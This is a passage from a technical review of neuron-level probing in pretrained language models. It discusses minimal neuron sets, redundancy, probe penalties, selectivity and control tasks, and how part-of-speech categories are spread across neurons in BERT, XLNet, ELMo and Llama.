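This score is higher when the gap between top and bottom is wider, so selecting penalties by it favours those that make a task look focused. The selected penalties also differed greatly between tasks. In BERT, $\lambda_1$ was $10^{-3}$ for part-of-speech and semantic tagging but $10^{-5}$ for CCG. The weaker penalty leaves weight on more neurons, which could make CCG look more distributed than it is. In their 2020 redundancy study, Dalvi and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for both penalties on every task, so their tasks are easier to compare.

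After ranking the neurons, one trains a new probe on only the top $N$ and increases $N$ until the probe's accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the oracle's. Those $N$ neurons are the task's minimal neuron set.

### At least 92% redundant

Dalvi and colleagues allowed each minimal set to fall 3% short of the oracle. These are their results for the word tasks, with the oracle's accuracy in brackets:

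| Task | BERT, neurons | BERT, accuracy | XLNet, neurons | XLNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 290 | 94.3% (95.7%) | 280 | 95.6% (96.1%) |
| SEM | 330 | 90.8% (92.2%) | 290 | 91.1% (92.2%) |
| CCG | 330 | 88.7% (89.9%) | 690 | 89.8% (90.2%) |
| Chunking | 750 | 93.8% (94.4%) | 660 | 93.0% (94.1%) |

On the sentence tasks, BERT needed between 10 neurons (QQP) and 320 (RTE). The largest set for any task in either model is thus BERT's 750 for chunking. It leaves out

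$$1 - \frac{750}{9{,}984} \approx 92.5\%$$

of the neurons, and every other set leaves out more. This is the source of the claim that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any one task. Dalvi and colleagues write that one can prune them "without any loss", which is a little too strong, since BERT's sets lose 1.2 points on average on the word tasks and 1.0 on the sentence tasks.

They also suggest that more complex tasks need more neurons. XLNet's results fit this, but BERT needs no more neurons for CCG, the task closest to full parsing, than for semantic tagging. BERT's chunking set is more than twice as large as its CCG set, but the chunking set loses 0.6 points and the CCG set loses 1.2. The difference in size would probably be smaller if both sets lost the same amount.

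A 92% reduction is no more than one can get by keeping one whole layer and discarding the other twelve, which removes 92.3% of the neurons. On chunking, a probe on BERT's seventh layer alone reaches 95.1%. The 750 neurons that the ranking picked from all over the network are about as many as a layer contains, and they score lower, at 93.8%. The sets for the other three tasks are more informative, since each is less than half the size of a layer.

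The ranked sets are not the only ones that work. Clustering, which uses no labels to choose neurons, keeps 378 of BERT's neurons on semantic tagging at a threshold of 0.9. These score 91.8%, a point more than the 330 neurons that the ranking selected using labels. On CCG, clustering keeps 429 neurons, which score 89.9%, against 88.7% for the ranked 330. The clustered sets are larger, so the comparison slightly favors them, but evidently many different sets of a few hundred neurons would be sufficient. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) also concludes that many subsets with the same information coexist in a network. Dalvi and colleagues note that trying every combination is infeasible, so they look for only one sufficient set, which is "minimal" only in the sense that the search stopped there.

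Dalvi and colleagues also built a more efficient way to reuse pretrained models. It runs only as many layers as a task needs, removes similar neurons by clustering, and trains a classifier on the top-ranked neurons that remain. Skipping layers made BERT 2.8 times faster and XLNet 6.2 times faster on the word tasks, but only 1.1 and 1.6 times faster on the sentence tasks.

### A stricter tolerance gives larger sets

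Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of only half a percentage point. Besides BERT and XLNet, they tested ELMo and Transformer-ELMo. ELMo is a recurrent language model from 2018 with three layers of 1,024 neurons each. Transformer-ELMo replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and has seven layers of the same width.

| | BERT | XLNet | Transformer-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
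| POS | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| SEM | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

CCG needs a third of ELMo's neurons and only 15% of BERT's, but that third is fewer neurons, so ELMo looks more distributed than BERT by share and less distributed by count. The count is probably the better guide, because BERT's total is large partly from including the same 768 coordinates thirteen times, which lowers every percentage for reasons unrelated to the task. On part-of-speech tagging, all four models need between 368 and 430 neurons, although BERT has more than three times as many neurons in total as ELMo.

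Durrani and colleagues repeated the search with a tolerance of 2 points. BERT's set for CCG shrank from 1,500 neurons to 698, its chunking set from 1,000 to 600, and its sets for part-of-speech and semantic tagging from 400 to 250. Transformer-ELMo's CCG set shrank most, from 2,365 to 716. At this looser tolerance, the CCG sets of all four models contain between 675 and 734 neurons, so the large differences between models at the half-point tolerance almost disappear.

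The counts are this sensitive because adding neurons barely raises accuracy once it is close to the oracle's. On BERT's CCG test data, the 698 neurons score 91.7% and the 1,500 neurons 92.4%, so the last 802 neurons add about 0.6 points. The oracle scores 92.2%, so the 698 would have met even the strict tolerance on those data. Random variation between training runs could easily move the stopping point by hundreds of neurons. A claim such as "CCG needs 15% of BERT" therefore needs to state its tolerance, and even with the tolerance stated, the percentage is not a stable property of the model.

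One clear advantage of the smaller probes is that they memorise less. For semantic tagging in BERT, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on arbitrary labels rises from 5.8 points with all neurons to 27.2 with the selected 400. For CCG it rises only from 7.3 to 15.1. Any 400 neurons would give some of this gain, since a smaller probe has fewer weights for memorising labels. Durrani and colleagues give no figures for random sets of the same size.

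### Keeping only the top, random or bottom fifth

To check that the ranking means something, Durrani and colleagues masked four fifths of the neurons and kept the top fifth, a random fifth or the bottom fifth. These are the full results for BERT:

| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| SEM | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
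| Chunking | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% |
| CCG | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% |

The order is right on every task, so the ranking reflects what this probe relies on. But a low score does not show that the remaining neurons lack the information, because Durrani and colleagues did not retrain the probe after masking the others.

A probe's weights work only in combination. For example, a neuron whose activation is about 5 on every word carries no information about which label is correct, but its weight for one label may still be 1, offset by a constant of −5. Setting the neuron to zero then lowers that label's score by 5 on every word, and the probe almost never predicts it. A retrained probe would learn a new constant.

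In BERT, for example, the top fifth of neurons (about 2,000) scores 90.2% on part-of-speech tagging when the rest are masked, whereas a probe retrained on only 400 neurons scores 95.9%.

For the bottom of the ranking, the best evidence comes from the earlier recurrent networks, where Dalvi and colleagues both masked and retrained. In the translation model, on English part-of-speech tagging, they found:

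| Neurons kept | Masked | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

Retraining shrinks the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 62.6 points to 4.0, so the bottom fifth contained most of the information it seemed to lack. But neither retrained score is evidence of much grammatical knowledge, since giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%. A probe could reach 87.2% mostly by recognising the word.

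The ranking of neurons still matters in some cases, because information can be spread widely but unevenly among them. In a German model trained to predict the next word, a retrained probe scored 87.2% with the top tenth of the neurons and 41.7% with the bottom tenth.

The view that complex tasks are more distributed also rests on these masked scores. The weaker penalties on CCG may help explain why a random fifth of the neurons scores so well on that task, because they leave more weight on low-ranked neurons. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because semantic tagging had the same penalties as part-of-speech tagging and its random fifth still scored 64.3%. Without retrained scores for BERT's random and bottom sets, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between tasks comes from the model and how much from the probe.

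### Do sentence tasks need fewer neurons?

BERT's minimal sets average 425 neurons on the word tasks and 130 on the sentence tasks. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that word tasks need more capacity because the model must store knowledge about every word, while for sentence tasks the network filters its features into a few "high-level" ones.

That may be right, but the comparison can't show it because the two groups of tasks differ in too many other ways. Only the sentence tasks use a fine-tuned model, and their probe reads just the marker at the start of the text, whose vector fine-tuning has shaped to give the answer. The sentence tasks also have two or three classes or a single score as output, whereas CCG has 1,272 tags.

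The number of classes does not seem to be the main reason some tasks need more neurons than others. Of the word tasks, chunking has the fewest labels (22) but needs the most neurons in BERT. Among the sentence tasks, MNLI and RTE both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has three classes and needs only 30 neurons, while RTE has two and needs 320.

A much better predictor is the amount of training data for the task:

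| Task | Training examples | BERT, neurons | XLNet, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,702 | 30 | 90 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 10 | 20 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 40 | 20 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 30 | 70 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 290 | 300 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 190 | 170 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 320 | 400 |

In both models, every task with more than 60,000 examples needs fewer than 100 neurons, and every task with fewer than 6,000 needs at least 170. Dalvi and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. One possible explanation is that longer fine-tuning on the larger tasks encodes the answer more strongly in the marker's vector. Another is that the probe also learns from these examples, so its ranking is noisier on the small tasks and it needs more neurons to compensate. Seven tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

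It is easy to see how fine-tuning could produce very small sets. Suppose it moves the marker's vector in one direction for "yes" and in the opposite direction for "no". Coordinate $i$ of the vector is then

$$z_i = h_i + s\,d_i$$

where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the answer, $d_i$ is the size of the shift along that coordinate, and $h_i$ is everything else, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If $h_i$ is normally distributed and both answers are equally common, a simple cut-off on this one coordinate is right 84% of the time when $|d_i| = \sigma_i$, and 98% of the time when $|d_i| = 2\sigma_i$. A single neuron can then nearly solve the task. The same shift usually affects many coordinates, so the answer may be available in a great many neurons even though a probe needs only a few.

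Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) found something very similar in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned BERT on five of the GLUE tasks, then tried to classify sentences by applying a cut-off to one dimension of the last layer at a time. The best single dimension scored 91.4% on sentiment (SST-2), where the full model scored 91.9%. On QNLI it scored 89.7% against 90.1%, and on QQP 87.6% against 90.1%. The single-dimension scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of 768, but the bias should be small on test sets as large as those of QNLI and QQP.

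Dimensions with high variance tended to classify best. The simple model above predicts this, since the shift adds $d_i^2$ to a coordinate's variance. Rudman and colleagues counted the dimensions whose variance was at least five times the average, and found 2 in pretrained BERT and 62 after fine-tuning. The count of 62 pools five tasks and four training runs of each, so a single fine-tuned model probably has fewer. Pooling does not explain the rise in the largest variance, which went from 0.10 to 4.87 on average.

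On RTE, one dimension scored 61.7%, about the same as the full model's 61.0%, whereas Dalvi and colleagues needed 320 neurons. Both scores are poor, and with only 277 test pairs, the best of 768 dimensions could have scored well by luck. Still, the result suggests that Dalvi and colleagues needed 320 neurons partly because their ranking was noisy.

Fine-tuning can also change how models encode word-level properties. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) compares part-of-speech probes before and after fine-tuning on GLUE tasks. In XLNet and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the lowest-ranked 5% of neurons became much worse at predicting parts of speech, so the information was less widely spread. BERT changed least. The minimal sets of neurons for the word tasks might therefore have been somewhat different in the fine-tuned models, at least in XLNet.

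A two-way choice about a whole text can need few neurons even without fine-tuning. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, left the pretrained model unchanged and trained probes to tell human-written text from the output of each of six language models separately. The probes used the same marker at the start of the text, in the twelve layers above the embedding, which gives 9,216 neurons. Depending on the language model, 45 to 62 of these were enough for 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for all of them. The loss of up to 4.6 points is more than Dalvi and colleagues allowed. The number of neurons selected also depends on the L1 penalty. For text from GPT-2, a penalty ten times weaker selected about 500 neurons per probe instead of about 100.

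Blicharz and Grunwald then set the neurons that each probe had selected to their average values and ran the full probe again. Accuracy fell by 0.11 points or less for five of the six language models, and by 1.06 points for the sixth. The selected neurons were enough to achieve most of the accuracy, but the full probe lost little accuracy without them because thousands of other neurons held much the same information.

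Their task is not one of the GLUE tasks, so their result cannot show how small the neuron sets for QQP or MNLI would have been without fine-tuning. That would require ranking neurons for the same task in the same model before and after fine-tuning, and Dalvi and colleagues report only the results after fine-tuning.

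## Which linguistic properties sit in few neurons, and which are spread over many?

Probes need few neurons to recognise determiners, months and punctuation marks, but many to recognise nouns, verbs and place names. Researchers found this pattern first in recurrent translation models and later in BERT, XLNet and related transformers. It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the models, because the number of neurons a label needs also depends on how common the label is, how many different words carry it, and how the probe divides its weight among correlated neurons.

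### Translation models in 2018

Dalvi and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent translation models with 2,000 neurons each and fitted linear probes to the activations. For each label, they counted how many of the top-ranked neurons together hold 25% of the label's total weight. The count is 25 if the probe weights 100 neurons equally, and one if a single neuron has a quarter of all the weight.

Nouns, verbs and adjectives were each encoded in several dozen neurons. Full stops, adverbs such as "when" and "where", and German postpositions were encoded in fewer than ten, and the months of the year in a couple. One neuron in the English–French model responded most strongly to nine month names and the word "presidential". Place names were spread over many neurons.

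Some neurons ranked highly for several labels. All forms of adjectives shared some neurons, while comparatives and superlatives also had separate neurons. Another neuron separated two labels by taking high positive values on verbs like "supports" and high negative values on past-tense verbs like "misappropriated". Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the model "recognizes a hierarchy of linguistic properties". That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports, since a linear probe will reuse a neuron for two labels whenever their words have similar activations.

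The 25% rule measures how unevenly a probe spreads its weight, not how many neurons the probe needs. Dalvi and colleagues retrained probes on small sets of neurons for whole tasks, but not for single labels.

### Interjections, "to" and plural names in pretrained models

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues counted neurons per label in BERT, XLNet, ELMo and Transformer-ELMo. For each task, their ranking algorithm fills a minimal neuron set by taking the top neurons of every label. A label's count is the number of neurons in that set that the algorithm selected for it.

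| Task | Few neurons | Many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Interjections ("oh"); the word "to" | Plural proper nouns ("Americans") |
| Semantic tagging | Equating constructions ("as tall as you") | Organisations |
| Chunking | Particles inside a chunk | First word of a verb phrase |

In 2023, Durrani and colleagues reported that determiners and numbers took as few as 10 neurons. They also found that determiners and conjunctions took fewer neurons than nouns and verbs in multilingual BERT for English, German and French.

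Their explanations differ somewhat. In the 2020 study, they proposed that function words and unambiguous words need little context. In the 2023 study, they argued that open-class words, which belong to classes that freely admit new members, like nouns, occur in more varied contexts and so need more neurons.

Two of the examples fit these explanations less well than they seem to. Durrani and colleagues call interjections closed-class, but Universal Dependencies, the most widely used scheme for annotating grammar across languages, treats them as an open class. The Penn Treebank, the source of the part-of-speech labels, gives "to" its own tag, whether it is a preposition ("to Paris") or marks an infinitive ("to leave"). A probe can therefore predict that tag from the word alone, without any information about its grammatical role.

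### Layers and shared neurons in BERT and XLNet

Durrani and colleagues also recorded which layers the top neurons came from. In most models, the neurons for part-of-speech and semantic tagging came mainly from lower layers, and those for CCG supertagging came mainly from the final layers. BERT's neurons were more evenly spread, and every layer contributed some for part-of-speech and semantic tagging. The 2023 version of the experiment used about 500 neurons for part-of-speech tagging. No layer of BERT supplied more than about 80 of them, while one layer of XLNet supplied roughly 200.

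Neurons for single labels were also concentrated in particular layers. The neurons for adjectives and locations came mostly from the lowest layers in all four models, and those for foreign words from the last layers. When Durrani and colleagues probed for the grammatical relation between two words, most of the top neurons were in layers 4 and 5, so syntax is not always concentrated in the last layers.

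The 2020 study argues that one probe over all layers shows where a property is encoded more clearly than a separate probe for each layer. Separate probes on layers 1, 2 and 3 of Transformer-ELMo had scored almost the same on part-of-speech tagging, whereas the joint probe pointed clearly to layer 1. Some of this difference may come from the L1 penalty, which tends to drop the weaker of two similar neurons. A lack of top neurons in layers 2 and 3 is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing there.

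XLNet had far fewer neurons per label than the other models, although its minimal set for part-of-speech tagging was as large as BERT's. Durrani and colleagues infer that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to one label, while other models share neurons between labels. This follows because the algorithm fills the set with each label's top neurons. To fill a set of ten from two labels, it needs five from each if they have no top neurons in common, but ten from each if their top neurons are identical. With 400 neurons and 44 labels, the average would be about nine neurons per label if none were shared.

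A low count in XLNet is thus evidence of less sharing, but it does not show that the label could be predicted from fewer neurons than in BERT.

The scale of the activations might explain the contrast for part-of-speech tagging. If one neuron's activations are ten times larger than another's, the first needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the probe, so it ranks lower. Neither study reports adjusting for this. The strength of the penalties does not explain the contrast, because the search gave the same values for both models.

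A 2021 study, *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, calls BERT's neurons "highly polysemous and therefore more redundant" than XLNet's. But a neuron can help with several labels without duplicating another neuron, so polysemy doesn't imply redundancy. In the clustering results, BERT and XLNet were also about equally redundant.

### A probe that can score any set of neurons

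In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out another weakness of ranking neurons by probe weight. The weights depend on how strongly neurons correlate, how much they vary and how heavily the probe penalises large weights. A more direct method is to choose neurons by how well they predict the property, starting with the best single neuron and repeatedly adding whichever one helps most. But with an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way means training about 38,400 probes for every property.

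Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a probe that they fit only once. For each value $v$ of an attribute, such as "past" for tense, they estimate the average vector $\mu_v$ of the words with that value and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, which records how the dimensions vary together. They then treat those words as draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. For any set of dimensions $C$, the probability of $v$ is

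$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{v,C},\,\Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{v',C},\,\Sigma_{v',C})}$$

where $h_C$ is the part of the word's vector that lies in $C$, and $p(v)$ is how common the value is. The parameters for $C$ are simply the matching entries of $\mu_v$ and the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$, so a new set needs no new training.

They applied the probe to 36 languages and to attributes such as number, gender, case, tense, person and mood. They compared the final layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers regardless of context. Their main measure is the share of uncertainty about the attribute that the chosen dimensions remove:

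$$\frac{H(V) - H(V \mid h_C)}{H(V)}$$

Here $H(V)$ is the entropy of the attribute $V$, or how uncertain its value is before one sees the vector, and $H(V \mid h_C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Accuracy can be misleading. In Latin, the probe reached about 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would also reach about 65%, and the share of uncertainty removed was roughly zero.

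On average, two fastText dimensions removed 30.6% of the uncertainty about an attribute, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to 5.3 percentage points. Roughly 10 dimensions were enough to encode an attribute in fastText, compared with about 35 in BERT. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe fastText as more focal and BERT as more dispersed. In the Indic languages, however, BERT's top two dimensions held more of the information than fastText's. The overall difference is also modest relative to vector size, since 10 dimensions are about 3% of a fastText vector and 35 are about 5% of a BERT vector.

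This count of 35 is not comparable with the 400 neurons needed for part-of-speech tagging in BERT. The 35 neurons come from one layer and predict one attribute, while the 400 come from thirteen layers and distinguish 44 tags. The selection methods also treat duplicates differently. Once the greedy method has picked a neuron, selecting an exact copy of it adds no information, whereas a weight ranking with an L2 penalty may select both.

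The Gaussian probe is limited by its assumption that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which they often don't. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compared it with a newer probe on random sets of BERT dimensions. The newer probe extracted more information in 50% of trials with 10 dimensions, 58% with 50 and 99% with 250. The Gaussian probe is therefore competitive at about the set size of its main result, but much less reliable for large sets.

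### How a property can be distributed and still need few neurons

The same studies describe information in BERT as distributed across many neurons and report that a probe needs only a small fraction of them. These findings are compatible because a probe does not need every neuron that carries the information.

Suppose that each of 500 neurons weakly encodes the answer to a yes-or-no question, shifting up for "yes" and down for "no" by 0.2 standard deviations, with independent noise. If both answers are equally common, a probe using $k$ of these neurons is right with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is 58% with one neuron, 84% with 25 and 98% with 100. Any fifth of the neurons is therefore nearly sufficient, even though the information is spread over all 500. If only one neuron carried the answer, a random fifth would usually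 miss it.

So the informative comparison is between the top-ranked neurons and a random set of the same size, with a new probe trained on each. Durrani and colleagues supplied it in 2023, keeping 5% of the neurons for the tagging tasks and 10% for chunking:

| | POS, BERT | POS, XLNet | SEM, BERT | SEM, XLNet | Chunking, BERT | Chunking, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96.2% | 96.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
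| Top | 95.9% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 92.7% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Random | 94.1% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Bottom | 93.2% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 92.4% |

With retraining, a random 5% of BERT's neurons scores 94.1% on part-of-speech tagging, while a random 20% scores only 28.5% without it. Retraining also removes much of the apparent difference between focused and distributed tasks. Random neurons then score 1.8 points below the top neurons on part-of-speech tagging, 2.2 on semantic tagging and 2.4 on chunking. Durrani and colleagues do not report this comparison for CCG, the task they had found most distributed.

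The top-ranked neurons still perform better. On part-of-speech tagging in BERT, the random set gives 44% more errors than the top set, and the bottom set gives 67% more. The study reports no control scores for the random and bottom sets, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from recognising frequent words.

The contrast between BERT and XLNet also weakens. On part-of-speech tagging, the bottom neurons score 5.3 points below the top ones in XLNet and 2.7 points below in BERT, which fits the view that XLNet is more focused. On chunking, however, the gap is smaller in XLNet (2.3 points) than in BERT (3.4).

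If many small sets of neurons suffice, the neurons selected should also depend on details of the training data. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) trained chunking probes on three versions of a dataset and compared the neuron rankings. Any two lists of the top 10% of neurons shared between 21% and 27% of their neurons. Chance would give 10%, so the rankings agree somewhat, but most of the neurons on one list are missing from another.

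### Why would nouns take more neurons than determiners?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), which examines a newer model, Llama-3-8B (2024), using the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The autoencoder has 131,072 latents, or dictionary entries. For each part of speech, the researchers trained a probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish its words from all others.

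For some of the categories, the table gives the number of latents with a non-zero weight in the probe and the number of top-ranked latents needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the category's words. The second number was calculated here from the percentages in the paper.

| Category | Words in training data | Latents with non-zero weight | Latents to cover 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 29,289 | 10,043 | 34 |
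| Verbs | 18,642 | 7,404 | 52 |
| Adpositions ("in", "of") | 16,655 | 6,511 | 16 |
| Determiners | 14,307 | 2,647 | 11 |
| Adjectives | 11,489 | 8,877 | 81 |
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and") | 5,854 | 645 | 4 |
| Numbers | 3,368 | 1,001 | 12 |
| Subordinating conjunctions ("since") | 2,878 | 3,762 | 17 |
| Interjections | 1,860 | 1,010 | 38 |

**Frequency** matters partly because of how an L1 penalty works. Take a probe of the kind Durrani and colleagues used, with all its weights still at zero and only its constants fitted. Neuron $j$ then gains a weight for label $l$ only if

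$$n_l\,\lvert \bar z_{j,l} - \bar z_j \rvert > \lambda_1$$

where $n_l$ is the number of training words with that label, $\bar z_{j,l}$ is the neuron's average activation on those words, and $\bar z_j$ is its average on all words. For a label with 100 examples, the difference has to be 100 times as large as for a label with 10,000. A rare label will therefore tend to look focused, however the model encodes it.

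In Llama, interjections have few latents with non-zero weight, but covering 95% of them takes 38 latents, more than for nouns. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that the rarity of interjections may contribute to the low number of non-zero weights, even though they weighted the training examples to compensate for unequal class sizes. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) similarly attributes the low neuron count of a "mixed" dialect label to its rarity.

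Frequency cannot fully explain these differences. Determiners are more common than adjectives in the Llama data but have less than a third as many latents with non-zero weight. In the BERT experiments, the common word "to" takes few neurons, while plural proper nouns take many despite being fairly rare.

**The number of distinct words** with a given label explains more of the difference. A few latents that each respond to one form can cover a category with a handful of fixed forms, even if no latent represents the category itself. Bondielli and colleagues mainly interpret their results this way. In simple test sentences where the determiner was always "the", the determiner latents behaved identically every time. They varied only when the sentences alternated between "a" or "an" and no article.

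Numbers complicate this explanation because there are infinitely many of them, yet they take only 12 latents in Llama and about 10 neurons in BERT. Perhaps the similarity of the words' vectors matters instead, and strings of digits are easy to group together.

**Ambiguity** seems to separately increase the number of latents with non-zero weight. There are few subordinating conjunctions and they occur rarely, yet they have more of these latents than determiners, which are five times as common. Words like "since" and "after" can also be prepositions, so the probe has to separate two uses of the same word. Adpositions are ambiguous in the same way, and they have more than twice as many of these latents as determiners. Both categories need few latents for coverage, which is consistent with this explanation because a latent can count towards coverage even if it is also active on words of other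 categories.

The penalties are the same for every label within a task, so they cannot by themselves create a difference between interjections and plural proper nouns. They can do so indirectly, by favouring common labels or by splitting weight among correlated neurons. The penalties are more likely to affect comparisons between tasks. The 2018 study used the same penalties throughout, but the 2020 study chose them separately for each task and model. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the problem by not ranking neurons by weight.

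The other explanations received less attention. Durrani and colleagues used control tasks to test whether a probe memorises words, but only for whole tasks. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues excluded any value that appeared in fewer than 100 distinct words. This removed some very small categories, such as definiteness in Portuguese, which only articles mark, so their results provide little evidence about how open and closed classes differ.

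Word identity is evidently enough for most of the part-of-speech task, since a probe on Llama's input embeddings, which depend on the token but not its context, reached 88% accuracy. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role, because accuracy fell from 88% to 54% when they gave each distinct word a random part of speech. But that drop may only mean that the probe cannot memorise arbitrary labels as well as it learns real ones.

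The number of latents each category needs also changes with depth, enough to reverse the order of some categories. In layer 2 of Llama, covering 95% of adpositions took 71 latents and covering 95% of nouns took 12. In layer 30, adpositions took 16 and nouns took 34. Adpositions are a closed class and nouns an open one, so closed classes do not always need fewer units. A cleaner comparison of open and closed classes would train the probe on nouns sampled to match the frequency and vocabulary size of determiners, but none of these studies reports doing this.

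## Does the model use the neurons that the probes pick out?

A probe is a classifier outside the language model, and the model does not use the probe's weights. A neuron can therefore rank highly because the model relies on it, or only because the probe can detect the property from it. Experiments that change neurons inside the model suggest that these two groups of neurons overlap but are not the same. It is also not obvious that a probe's ranking is a good guide to where information is encoded.

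### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the control tasks in which every distinct word has a fixed, arbitrary label. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout, and "of" a plural noun, so a probe can score well only by memorising words. They define the probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

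On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its answers right by memorising words. Dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, did not raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

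As with semantic tagging and CCG, Durrani and colleagues found higher selectivity with fewer neurons on part-of-speech tagging. In BERT, selectivity was 14.5 points with all 9,984 neurons and 31.7 with the top 400. Accuracy on the real task hardly changed, so the gain came from the control task, where accuracy fell from about 82% to 64%. In XLNet, selectivity rose from 23.5 to 31.8. The probe on all neurons memorised more easily in BERT than in XLNet, but with 400 neurons selectivity was almost the same in both models.

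Selectivity is mainly a check on the probe, and one weakness of that check is that it assumes a high score on the control task comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) proposes a probe that works by prompting the model, and reports that it scored 74.5% on the control task's random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that a model's activations identify the word, which can also help with the control task.

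Hewitt and Liang's results show this effect. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. It is still commonly used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

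### What a probe finds in an untrained network

Another check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper reports similar false findings in BERT.

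It trained a probe on each layer of BERT-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and then did the same for 100 copies of the network with random weights. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The test estimates a p-value as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{100 + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. At the usual threshold of 5%, a result is not significant if five or more of the 100 copies match it.

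For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still hold information about parts of speech. Even a random embedding gives each word its own vector, and much of that distinction survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to nouns. In the outer layers, the probe may be finding little more than the identity of the word.

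These experiments used only 1,000 sentences for sentiment and 500 for parts of speech, so the probes were noisy and the tests could have missed real differences. The result is still relevant to the neuron rankings, because in most models the top neurons for part-of-speech tagging came from the lower layers. Ranking the neurons of a randomly initialised BERT in the same way would show how many "part-of-speech neurons" the method finds in an untrained model.

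### A good ranking or a good probe?

Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by how well a probe does with the top-ranked ones, and they usually use the same probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A bad ranking can score higher than a good one if its probe is stronger.

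They separated the two by giving each probe the other's ranking. One probe was the linear classifier whose weights Dalvi and colleagues used to rank neurons. The other was the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which picks neurons one at a time by how much each adds to its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov also introduced a ranking called Probeless that needs no probe. If $q_j(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ on words with value $z$ (such as "past" for tense), then its score is

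$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} \lvert q_j(z) - q_j(z') \rvert$$

A neuron ranks highly if its average activation differs a lot between values of a grammatical attribute. Antverg and Belinkov paired each of the two probes with seven rankings, which were the three rankings, the same three reversed, and a random one. They tested all fourteen pairings on multilingual BERT, in nine languages and at layers 2, 7 and 12. They had 156 cases, each a different combination of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

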